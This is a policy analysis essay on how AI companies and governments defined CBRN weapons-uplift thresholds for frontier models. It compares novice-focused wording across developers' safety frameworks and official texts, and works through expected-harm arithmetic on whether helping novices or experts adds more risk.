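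As a security argument, this has the same flaw as Anthropic's, since a thief could publish the weights. Google DeepMind seems to have taken some account of this. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 recommended Security Level 2 on RAND's scale, but version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks and a 24-hour response team. Version 3.1 also keeps the old reasoning, which fits awkwardly with the new recommendation. If the likely users can't steal the model, the reason to guard against better-resourced thieves must be that someone else might steal it and pass it on.

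Google DeepMind can also accept less security than recommended if other public models are about as capable and less well protected, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

### From help given to harm expected

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) changed what the threshold measures. Since 22 September 2025, a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives low-resourced actors uplift "in reference scenarios" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Reference scenarios are the company's detailed accounts of how an attack might happen. The framework doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell which attackers and weapons they include.

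Under version 2.0, testers had to judge how much a model improved a person's ability. Now they also need some idea of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, as in Anterola and colleagues' formula.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten low-resourced groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Their ability has gone up tenfold, which would surely be a "substantial increase" under version 2.0. The added expected harm is:

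10 × (0.001 − 0.0001) × 10,000 = 90 deaths a year

It is hard to say whether this model would reach the version 3.0 threshold, because Google DeepMind hasn't put a number on "severe". If the expected harm itself has to be severe, 90 deaths a year might not be enough. If a model only has to make a severe attack more likely, this one is well past the threshold.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. The definitions did need work, because the company had admitted in version 2.0 that it wasn't clear how far its levels would translate into real-world harm. But outsiders will find expected harm hard to check, and the company itself calls its estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little data on past attacks.

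Because the comparison is with a world without generative AI, other companies' chatbots don't affect whether a Gemini model has reached the threshold. But once it has, Google DeepMind can take them into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A rival's poorly protected model can therefore weaken the case for strong safeguards on Gemini.

### An alert that went away

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind examines it more closely and makes a response plan. Under version 3.1 of its framework, if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

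Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model from August 2025, reached Google DeepMind's CBRN alert threshold. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company at first couldn't rule out that Deep Think had also reached the critical level, but later concluded that it hadn't. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of the framework in September. In November, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold under the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

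On the biology benchmarks Google DeepMind published, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on questions about laboratory research and about as well on questions about troubleshooting virology work. So the alert probably went away because the company had changed what it was measuring. The new method isn't necessarily wrong, since the old one may have been too sensitive, but the two results don't show a fall in capability. The company kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

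The tests found little uplift. Experts worked through attack scenarios and compared the model's answers with what was available on the internet alone. For biological, chemical and radiological threats, the model mostly saved time. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was already online. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

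For chemical and biological threats, outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users, but had "minimal and sometimes negative utility" for people with less training. With a novice threshold, Google DeepMind could have set aside the finding about trained users. Because its threshold instead covers low-resourced actors, including trained people of modest means, the company had to consider whether the time saved was enough to add expected harm at severe scale, and concluded that it was not.

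Much of the evidence still concerned skill. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Such a trial is useful for the first row of the table above, but it can't show how much a model helps a trained scientist with few resources.

### A second level for smaller attacks

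Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, kept the wording of the critical level and added a "tracked capability level" beneath it. The new level covers uplift to the same low to medium resourced actors where this creates a "material risk" of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". According to Flynn and colleagues' post, updated the same day, its purpose is to spot less extreme risks sooner. Version 3.1 got only this short addition to an old post, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, notes that it was the only version without its own press release.

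The new level changed when the framework's requirements start to apply. Google DeepMind must now develop and test safeguards for a model at the tracked level, and get internal approval that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. At the critical level it must also produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework doesn't recommend a particular level of security for a model that has reached only the tracked level, so the company must decide what is adequate.

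Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against the two CBRN levels separately. Both levels concern low-resourced actors and differ in how much damage those actors could do. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their upper thresholds mainly for help with expert work. Google DeepMind has had no separate level for such help since it dropped "bio expert enablement" in February 2025, so a model that helped only a well-funded team of specialists design a new weapon might not reach either of its CBRN levels.

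## How much of the wording came from governments?

Very little of the wording came from governments. Officials spread a general phrase about lowering "barriers to entry" for weapons, but their main texts don't mention an introductory biology course, an undergraduate STEM degree or a low-resourced actor. The closest official wording is "non-experts", in a US executive order of October 2023. By then OpenAI had been writing publicly about people without scientific training for seven months. The idea of a framework with thresholds mostly passed from companies to governments.

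### The missing comma

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which CNAS (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the text of the agreement, committed them to testing new models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, for example whether a model could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". It didn't specify whose barriers, and it left out nuclear weapons. It also set no threshold, so a company could keep this promise by testing a model, whatever the results.

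The G7 countries agreed the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The code's weapons passage is nearly the same as the White House's. The G7 added nuclear weapons and the words "including for non-state actors", and dropped the first comma from "design, acquisition, or use".

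Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that introduce the law, contains a list of risks that it credits to "international approaches". The list closely follows the G7's and repeats the mistake of writing "design acquisition" without the comma (European Commission, *Recital 110*), but it omits the reference to non-state actors. The European Parliament adopted its position on the law in March 2024, and the EU published the final text on 12 July (European Union, 2024).

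A year later, on 10 July 2025, the European Commission released the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), which CSET describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. The Code cites recital 110 and lists CBRN among four risks that companies must always consider. It covers models that significantly lower barriers "for malicious actors" or significantly increase the damage such actors could do. A malicious actor could be a student or a team of weapons scientists, so the Code is broader than any of the three companies' lower thresholds.

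The phrase therefore appeared in four official texts over two years, none of which specified a skill level. It is unclear who wrote it first. The White House published it, but seven companies had agreed to it, and biosecurity researchers were also writing about barriers to misuse by June 2023.

### Non-experts, non-state actors and "less sophisticated" ones

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on the day the G7 agreed its code. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could do very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The first example it gave was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

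The definition gave the non-expert only as an example, so a model that helped only specialists could also meet it if the danger was serious enough. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, and also if someone could easily modify it to become dangerous. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) explained that people could often train away a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars.

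In practice, the order used computing power to decide which developers had to report to the government. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that the reporting threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such models mostly help people who already know some biology, so the order's strictest threshold applied to models that were probably of little use to the non-experts in its definition.

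The British government used vaguer language in the papers it published before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *Frontier AI* said that AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering barriers for "less sophisticated threat actors". An annex, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, defines "almost certain" as a probability of at least 95%.

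The sentence was about attacks of every kind, and the annex expected digital ones to be the most likely, so it was not a very confident forecast about novices and weapons in particular. On weapons, the annex predicted that AI could help violent non-state groups assemble knowledge. It expected them to still have trouble getting equipment and tacit knowledge, though these barriers had been falling.

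The main paper also stated that nobody knew whether AI added anything to a web search, because studies hadn't controlled for it. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs' summary published less than a week later, was more definite. It states that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors" to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons. The first controlled studies came almost three months later and didn't confirm this.

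At the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU used another term. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), agreed on 22 May, they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, "as well as their means of delivery".

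The phrase "non-state actors" probably comes from arms control. The same paragraph cites UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required countries to keep weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery away from non-state actors. The term also lets diplomats agree on the threat from terrorists without discussing one another's weapons programmes. CSIS noted that the discussion of cyberattacks at Bletchley had likewise seemed limited to non-state actors.

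But a non-state attacker need not be a novice. A model that helped only people like Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist could fit the ministers' description without reaching a novice threshold.

### What the dates can show

| Date | Text | Who might get the help |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card | Individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Not specified |
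| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Not specified in the threshold |
| 26 October 2023 | UK discussion paper | Less sophisticated threat actors |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 code | Anyone, including non-state actors |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Non-experts, as an example |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | People with basic training, at its High level |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Non-experts, with a separate level for experts |
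| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Non-state actors |
| 12 July 2024 | EU AI Act, recital 110 | Not specified |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 | People with basic STEM backgrounds |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 2.0 | Low-resourced actors |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors |

OpenAI probably didn't take its novice level from the executive order, although the order came out seven weeks earlier. In an update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as already in preparation. The wording is also quite different, since the order mentions neither basic training nor a biology course. The order may still have encouraged OpenAI to treat help for novices as serious enough for its High level, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

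Google DeepMind more plausibly borrowed from the order, since it used the order's term "non-expert" less than seven months later. But "non-expert" is an ordinary term, the company called the threshold "bio amateur enablement", and it dropped both "non-expert" and "amateur" in February 2025. Anthropic could have drawn on either the order or OpenAI's framework when it chose "basic STEM backgrounds". OpenAI's wording is closer, because it also describes a person by their education.

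The EU Code allows a better test of government influence because the companies revised their frameworks after it came out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates Google DeepMind's version 3.0 to September 2025, ten weeks after the Code. That version didn't adopt the Code's term "malicious actors". Anthropic and OpenAI also kept their own descriptions of the attacker in 2026, although official wording was available.

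### What officials took from companies

In the clearest case of borrowing, the British government borrowed from companies. On 27 October 2023 it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of good practices for developers. The first practice, "responsible capability scaling", had the same main parts as the policies that Anthropic and ARC Evals had described in September: thresholds, safeguards tied to them and readiness to pause.

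The UK Government said it had gathered its list from companies and researchers, and its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as something several companies were already doing. The same announcement said that the Technology Secretary had asked companies in September to publish their safety policies. It didn't give the exact date, so the request may have come before or after Anthropic published. Even if the request came first, it could have sped up Anthropic's work, but Anthropic could hardly have produced a whole policy in under three weeks.

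As an example of a threshold, the British paper suggested avoiding models that significantly increased the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It left companies to specify the attacker's skill level, but asked for thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. The novice thresholds don't meet this standard because observers could disagree about what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

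METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released detailed frameworks before companies promised at Seoul to write them. The EU also adopted tiers. Under its Code of Practice, signatories must have a framework and may use "systemic risk tiers" that they define themselves to decide which risks are acceptable. A company can therefore choose a novice tier, though the Code doesn't require one.

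Companies that fill in METR's template for developers will be using some official language for a practice that other companies invented. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own summary of company policies. An earlier version (METR, 2025) repeats the Code's descriptions of the risks almost word for word.

### Shared advisers

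Similar wording can also come from people who advise both sides. The eight experts who commented on the British discussion paper included William Isaac of Google DeepMind; Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which ARC Evals grew; and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. The government stressed that the paper didn't represent the reviewers' views, and nothing shows that any of them suggested the phrase about less sophisticated actors.

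Officials had also heard directly from the companies, through Anthropic's private briefings and Dario Amodei's Senate testimony. The order's drafters may have taken the term "non-experts" from one of those briefings, from press coverage of the testimony, or from the same biosecurity researchers the companies consulted. The public record doesn't show which.

So the official texts don't all independently confirm that novices are the main danger, because several repeat an earlier text and they drew on much the same small body of research. The British papers may be a partial exception, because the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* says the work used intelligence assessments, but outsiders can't check those.

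### After the executive order

The federal definition lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Another executive order that month made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI and asked for an action plan within 180 days. The new order defined only one term, "artificial intelligence".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first draft of guidance on the misuse of dual-use models in July 2024, too late to influence any of the companies' first frameworks. The guidance recommends that tests mimic how people would be expected to use a model, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

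Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, needed an exact definition of a non-expert for a study. They started from the research literature and the companies' frameworks, which they read as largely requiring non-expert users. For biology, they recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but hadn't finished a degree in it. That is close to OpenAI's 2023 example of an introductory biology course. A biology graduate would have had too much training for the study but might still fall under Anthropic's threshold.

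The next major federal order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, was about cyberattacks, so it didn't replace the 2023 wording on weapons and non-experts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order sets up a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days with a qualifying model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) points out that the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. By July 2026 Congress had proposals for compulsory testing of some models before release, but hadn't passed them.

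State law has partly filled the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Neither law specifies who the attacker must be. California's weapons provision refers to a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. The phrase describes the quality of the help, so the recipient could be a beginner or a specialist. A model that gave expert-level help only to trained biologists could therefore create a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching the novice threshold in its developer's framework.

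## How did the same threshold spread to other developers?

In May 2024, sixteen organisations promised to publish safety frameworks, and Amazon, Microsoft and others wrote theirs to keep that promise. The promise led more developers to set thresholds, but it didn't cover attackers or weapons. The companies chose those details themselves, so the promise doesn't explain why several of them based their thresholds on people with little training. Amazon's threshold closely resembles Anthropic's, while those of Microsoft and Meta partly resemble it. xAI hasn't named a skill level for weapons.

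### The promise made in Seoul

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) came out on 21 May, a day before ministers at the same summit issued their statement about non-state actors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already had frameworks, signed the commitments. So did Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. By 7 February 2025, the UK Government had added later signatories to its list.

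Each signatory promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which those risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. The company would check how close its models were to the thresholds, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them.

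Signatories could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people would use the model. A company could therefore have kept its promise with a threshold for expert uplift, or with one that didn't mention the attacker. But signatories also had to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

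Most companies did the first part of this better than the second. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The low totals are unsurprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their standards. The result on risk tolerance is more worrying, because defining acceptable risk is very close to what the companies had promised in Seoul.

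### Amazon's non-expert has to succeed reliably

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cites the Seoul commitments and sets a single weapons threshold. A model reaches it if it can give interactive, expert-level instruction that goes far enough beyond public sources to let a "non-subject matter expert" "reliably" make and use a CBRN weapon. Amazon won't release such a model to the public without appropriate safeguards.

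This is a higher bar than Anthropic's, because the person must be able to reliably both produce and deploy the weapon. If a model raised a beginner's chance of success from almost nothing to one in ten, most people would call that significant help, but the beginner would still be unreliable. If the main worry is the large number of beginners, one in ten is already alarming, since a hundred attempts would produce about ten weapons.

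Amazon doesn't define "non-subject matter expert" in its framework. Read plainly, the term covers both a school leaver and a physics professor, since neither is an expert in biology. Amazon is more specific about cyberattacks, where it describes a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. It doesn't explain why its weapons threshold starts with someone less skilled than that, or why it chose non-experts at all, although the Seoul commitments called for an explanation.

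Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had to turn Amazon's phrases into testable criteria. They counted instruction as expert-level if it matched that of an educator with a relevant doctorate who was used to teaching non-experts. They took reliability to mean that users succeed "with a given frequency", and they tested only scenarios meant to cause at least 100 casualties. They left out people with no relevant training, except in the nuclear part of the study. They therefore tested a narrower group than the one in Amazon's framework, which seems to include complete beginners.

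Amazon was still using the framework in January 2026. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the new model scored 0.29 on a difficult test of practical virology, compared with 0.15 for the older Nova 1.0 Pro. This score suggests how well the model could advise someone, but not whether a beginner could follow the advice. The criteria that Gupta and colleagues published later in 2026 still follow Amazon's original wording, so the company doesn't seem to have changed its threshold.

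### Microsoft puts the least skilled last

Microsoft published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025. (OpenAI later used the same title for its own legal framework.) Microsoft's weapons levels, as they stood that May, match those in OpenAI's 2023 Beta almost line by line:

| Who the model helps, and with what | Microsoft (2025) | OpenAI's Beta (2023) |
|---|---|---|
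| An expert, with a known threat | Medium | Medium |
| Someone with a STEM education (Microsoft) or basic training (OpenAI), with a known threat | High | High |
| A low-skilled person (Microsoft) or anyone (OpenAI), with a known threat | Critical | Critical |
| An expert, with a novel threat | High | High |
| An expert, with a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |

Microsoft very probably started from OpenAI's text, since two companies are unlikely to have arrived at all five rows separately. OpenAI abandoned much of this scheme in April 2025, two months after Microsoft published its version.

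Microsoft's framework follows the rule that frameworks begin with novices, even though its Medium level covers help for experts with a known weapon, because the entry trigger is High. Under the February 2026 revision, Microsoft may release a model rated Low or Medium with appropriate safeguards. A model rated High or Critical first needs further review and extra protections that bring its rating down to Medium or Low. OpenAI's Beta likewise allowed the release of models that help experts with a known weapon and set the entry trigger at High.

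The less skilled of the two people Microsoft describes at High has a STEM education. Anthropic would call that person a novice, but Microsoft calls them medium-skilled. A novice in the strict sense, with no scientific education, appears only at Critical, Microsoft's top level. This difference has little effect on when safeguards begin, because a model that could guide someone with no scientific education could almost certainly guide a science graduate too, and would already be rated High. But the safeguards are stronger at Critical. Microsoft protects a High model against most cybercrime groups and insiders, while for a Critical model it requires its strongest security, which it says the industry still has to develop.

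Microsoft's baseline may matter more than its labels. The company considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, "including currently available open-weights models". Anthropic's 2024 policy and OpenAI's framework instead compare models with the tools available in a past year. If another developer released an open-weights model that could coach a science graduate, Microsoft's next model might add very little and stay below High, even if it could coach the graduate just as well.

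Microsoft's 2026 revision kept the four levels and added two subjects, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company still traces the framework to the promise it made in Seoul.

### Meta's threshold also covers experts

Meta begins with the disasters it wants to prevent and works backwards to "threat scenarios", which describe how someone might cause them. Two of the scenarios in its first framework involved small cells of attackers with low or moderate skill. In one they gained enough ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work, and in the other they could consistently carry out difficult laboratory procedures. Members of a cell can work together, which gives them an advantage over a lone beginner. Meta doesn't say where moderate skill ends, so a cell might include someone with a biology degree.

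Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that document in 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*, which announced the new framework alongside a safety report on Meta's Muse Spark model, called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". The framework keeps the attackers with low or moderate skill but changes their second scenario, which now covers help that would make an otherwise low-impact attack worse and no longer requires the attackers to carry out laboratory procedures consistently. A model might therefore meet it by improving a crude plan, without teaching anyone the hands-on skill that Kathleen Vogel and other sceptics thought hard to acquire.

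Meta also changed how much help a model must give to reach a threshold. In version 1.1, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Under the new framework, a model reaches High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one. If two companies' chatbots could each give an attacker the same vital help, neither would uniquely enable the attack, but both could contribute substantially. The new wording is therefore stricter, since a company can no longer stay below the threshold just because a competitor's model offers the same help.

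Meta had promised to stop developing a model that reached Critical, the top level, if the company couldn't reduce the risk. It now says it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves more to its own judgement.

The High level applies to every scenario on Meta's list, including some that involve experts. In one, a well-resourced, highly skilled group produces a known weapon with a high impact. If a model could contribute substantially to that, Meta would have to add safeguards before release, even if the model was useless to beginners. Microsoft would probably rate the same model Medium, and Anthropic's lower threshold wouldn't cover it. Meta's framework also covers novices, but it is the clearest exception among the large developers to the pattern of starting with them.

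In the scenario involving attackers with low or moderate skill, Meta is concerned about known weapons of "medium" impact, and in the one involving skilled groups, it is concerned about worse ones. Its examples of what a model would need to help the less skilled attackers include doctoral-level ability in the relevant speciality and the ability to summarise technical material for a non-expert. The ability to summarise matters because a model that can't explain its expert knowledge would be of little use to a beginner.

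### xAI measures refusals instead

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Seoul commitments but took a different approach. In August 2025, xAI (2025) warned that advanced models without safeguards could "lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" seeking weapons, much as governments had. It did not say how skilled those people would be.

xAI's framework dated 30 December 2025 set a numerical threshold for release, which is rare in these documents. With the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the company had written a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI would release a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The company also named public tests of what its models knew, but had not yet set a threshold for them.

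A novice threshold measures how much a model could help someone if it complied, and the developer adds safeguards once it could help enough. xAI's numerical limit measures how often the model complies, so it tests the safeguards themselves. Outsiders could check this limit more easily than "significant" uplift if they had the questions. It also doesn't require estimating how much a beginner could learn, since it is the same for weak and very capable models.

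But a refusal rate doesn't measure who benefits from the answers that get through. A specialist might need only one missing fact, while a beginner would need many answers and help understanding them. A limit on lapses therefore probably protects less well against specialists than against beginners. The company would need to decide what kind of attacker it was guarding against before it could judge whether 1 in 20 was low enough.

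The weapons section of the June 2026 version no longer includes the number. xAI (2026) instead refers to risk tiers and an overall judgement based on all the evidence. It still doesn't name a skill level for CBRN weapons, although it mentions "less sophisticated actors" when discussing cyberattacks.

Official language had more influence here than at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The new version follows the EU's Code of Practice in its list of risks and credits the Code for some of its terms. Its warning about barriers to entry now refers to "malicious actors", as the Code does, instead of "bad actors". The Code doesn't specify a novice, so a company that follows it closely doesn't need to either.

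### A smaller signatory and its advisers

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists the potential for misuse in developing biological weapons among the capabilities that require stronger protections. Its public summary sets out four levels each of safeguards against misuse and security against theft. Level 2 against misuse includes real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts. The summary doesn't specify the attacker's level of skill.

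G42 wrote its framework with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its own framework. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is an example of how a developer might manage severe risks. The dangers it lists include a model that could enable "a nontechnical expert" to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that helps experts develop a weapon of the greatest severity.

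A company that asked METR for help would therefore have come across the distinction between non-experts and experts, even if it hadn't read its competitors' policies. METR didn't necessarily supply any company's wording, though. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" isn't METR's phrase, and G42's summary doesn't use the distinction.

### What the Frontier Model Forum found in common

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds of its six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had published a framework. The comparison left out xAI, the large developer whose approach differed most from the others', because it was not a member.

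The Frontier Model Forum concluded that the six frameworks contained slight variations on one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it makes people with limited scientific expertise significantly more able to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat than they would be with other resources. The Forum, which had held discussions with people from universities, industry and government, called this "non-expert uplift" and described it as an emerging consensus among both companies and biosafety specialists.

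The Forum found "only full consensus on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors". Companies could agree on that and still disagree about how much uplift is too much or what to do about it. The Forum noted that several companies also had thresholds for highly skilled attackers, and that these might matter too.

Even this agreement depended partly on how the Forum interpreted and selected the thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold referred to a "low-resourced" attacker, who could still be skilled. Microsoft used the term "low-skilled" only at its highest level. The Forum's table showed only thresholds "where there is key consensus", and it omitted several of Meta's scenarios. All six companies worried about people far less capable than a state weapons team, but they did not all describe the same kind of person.

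Information alone might not get a beginner a laboratory or materials, so the Forum did not treat crossing the threshold as proof that beginners could now make weapons. It recommended using the threshold mainly to decide whether to do more assessment or add safeguards, and considering it together with other thresholds.

Several questions remained open besides the meaning of "significant" and the choice of baseline. The Forum thought one test would rarely settle whether a model had crossed the threshold, and that companies should combine several kinds of evidence, but it didn't know which combination would be enough. It was also unclear how test results translate into real-world risk. Amazon and Meta had required attackers to succeed "reliably" or "consistently", which the Forum thought could be a useful way to account for practical obstacles. Meta has since dropped "consistently" from its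 scenarios.

The brief mostly recorded an existing agreement. The companies had already published every threshold in its table, so the brief can't have caused them. The companies also didn't move towards its wording afterwards. Google DeepMind widened its description to "low to medium resourced" attackers that September, and Meta's 2026 framework still covers skilled groups as well as beginners. In December 2025, xAI cited the Forum's best practices on testing but didn't adopt its threshold, and by June 2026 it had removed the reference.

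The Forum may still have helped bring about the agreement before it wrote the brief. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it planned to share its confidential list of worrying capabilities with the Forum, and Amazon's framework takes its explanation of uplift studies from an earlier Forum publication. Companies that discuss the same threats in the same meetings are likely to describe them similarly. Outsiders can't tell how much of the wording came from the Forum, because it published its conclusions but not its discussions.

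By July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had turned to a danger that the core threshold describes less well. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may gain new abilities when they can operate specialised biological software. Testers who examine the agent and the software separately could miss those abilities. The 2025 threshold is based on how much a model helps a person with limited expertise, but an agent that plans the work and runs the software would leave that person with much less to do.

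## Why start with the least skilled attackers?

The usual reason for starting with novices is that there are so many of them. This is the actor-pool argument, which Anthropic and OpenAI each put in a sentence or two beside their thresholds. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Very few people can make a weapon that could kill thousands.
2. In any large population, a tiny share of people would like to.
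3. So people who both want to and can are extremely rare, and people who want to but can't are much more common.
4. A model that works like an expert adviser would enable some of the people who can't.
5. Defences won't improve fast enough to make up for this.
6. Developers should therefore have strong safeguards ready by the time a model can help novices.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the argument as written includes no comparison between novices and more skilled attackers. Experts could also use a better model, and they start much closer to a working weapon. Starting with novices is justified only if helping them adds more harm than helping experts does, and showing that requires some arithmetic.

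### The formula

For any group of people, the harm to expect in a year is:

expected harm = people in the group × share with intent × chance of success × harm per success

This is Anterola and colleagues' formula, with the number of attempts written as the size of the group times the share of its members who would try.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million in each group has intent in a given year, and that a new model helps both groups.

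| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 10,000 | 10 million |
| People with intent | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with the model | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected successes without the model | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected successes with the model | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Added by the model | 0.001 | 0.009 |

(A hundredth of a person with intent means that such an expert turns up about once a century.)

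The model raises an expert's chance of success by 10 percentage points and a novice's by only 0.09, and 999 of every 1,000 novices who try will still fail. But there are a thousand times as many novices as experts, so the model adds nine times as many successful attacks by novices as by experts.

Now suppose that an expert's attack does 100 times as much harm as a novice's. If a novice's successful attack counts as one unit of harm, the model adds 0.1 units through experts (0.001 × 100) and 0.009 through novices, so experts now account for about eleven times as much added harm. Helping experts is worse than helping novices only if an expert's attack is more than nine times as harmful.

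In general, helping novices adds more harm as long as:

ratio of people × ratio of intent × ratio of gains > ratio of harm

Each of the first three ratios is the novices' figure divided by the experts', and the last is the experts' figure divided by the novices'. In the example, the left side is 1,000 × 1 × 0.009 = 9. The actor-pool argument focuses on the first ratio, which is very large, but the conclusion depends on all four.

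### Where the argument came from

The argument predates chatbots. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a version of it to explain why humanity has never heard from other civilisations in the galaxy. His model uses the number of people who could end civilisation and the chance that each of them does so in a given year. Dividing 0.7 by the product of the two gives roughly the number of years within which a civilisation has an even chance of ending. If each person's chance is one in ten million, that is 700 years with 10,000 such people and seven years with a million.

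To estimate roughly how many people might soon have such power, Sotos counted the scientists who had co-authored at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. He found almost 180,000, but acknowledged that far fewer were actually engineering organisms. His model isolates the effect of more people having this power. It can't show whether experts or novices pose the greater danger, because it assumes that every attempt succeeds and that every success is equally catastrophic.

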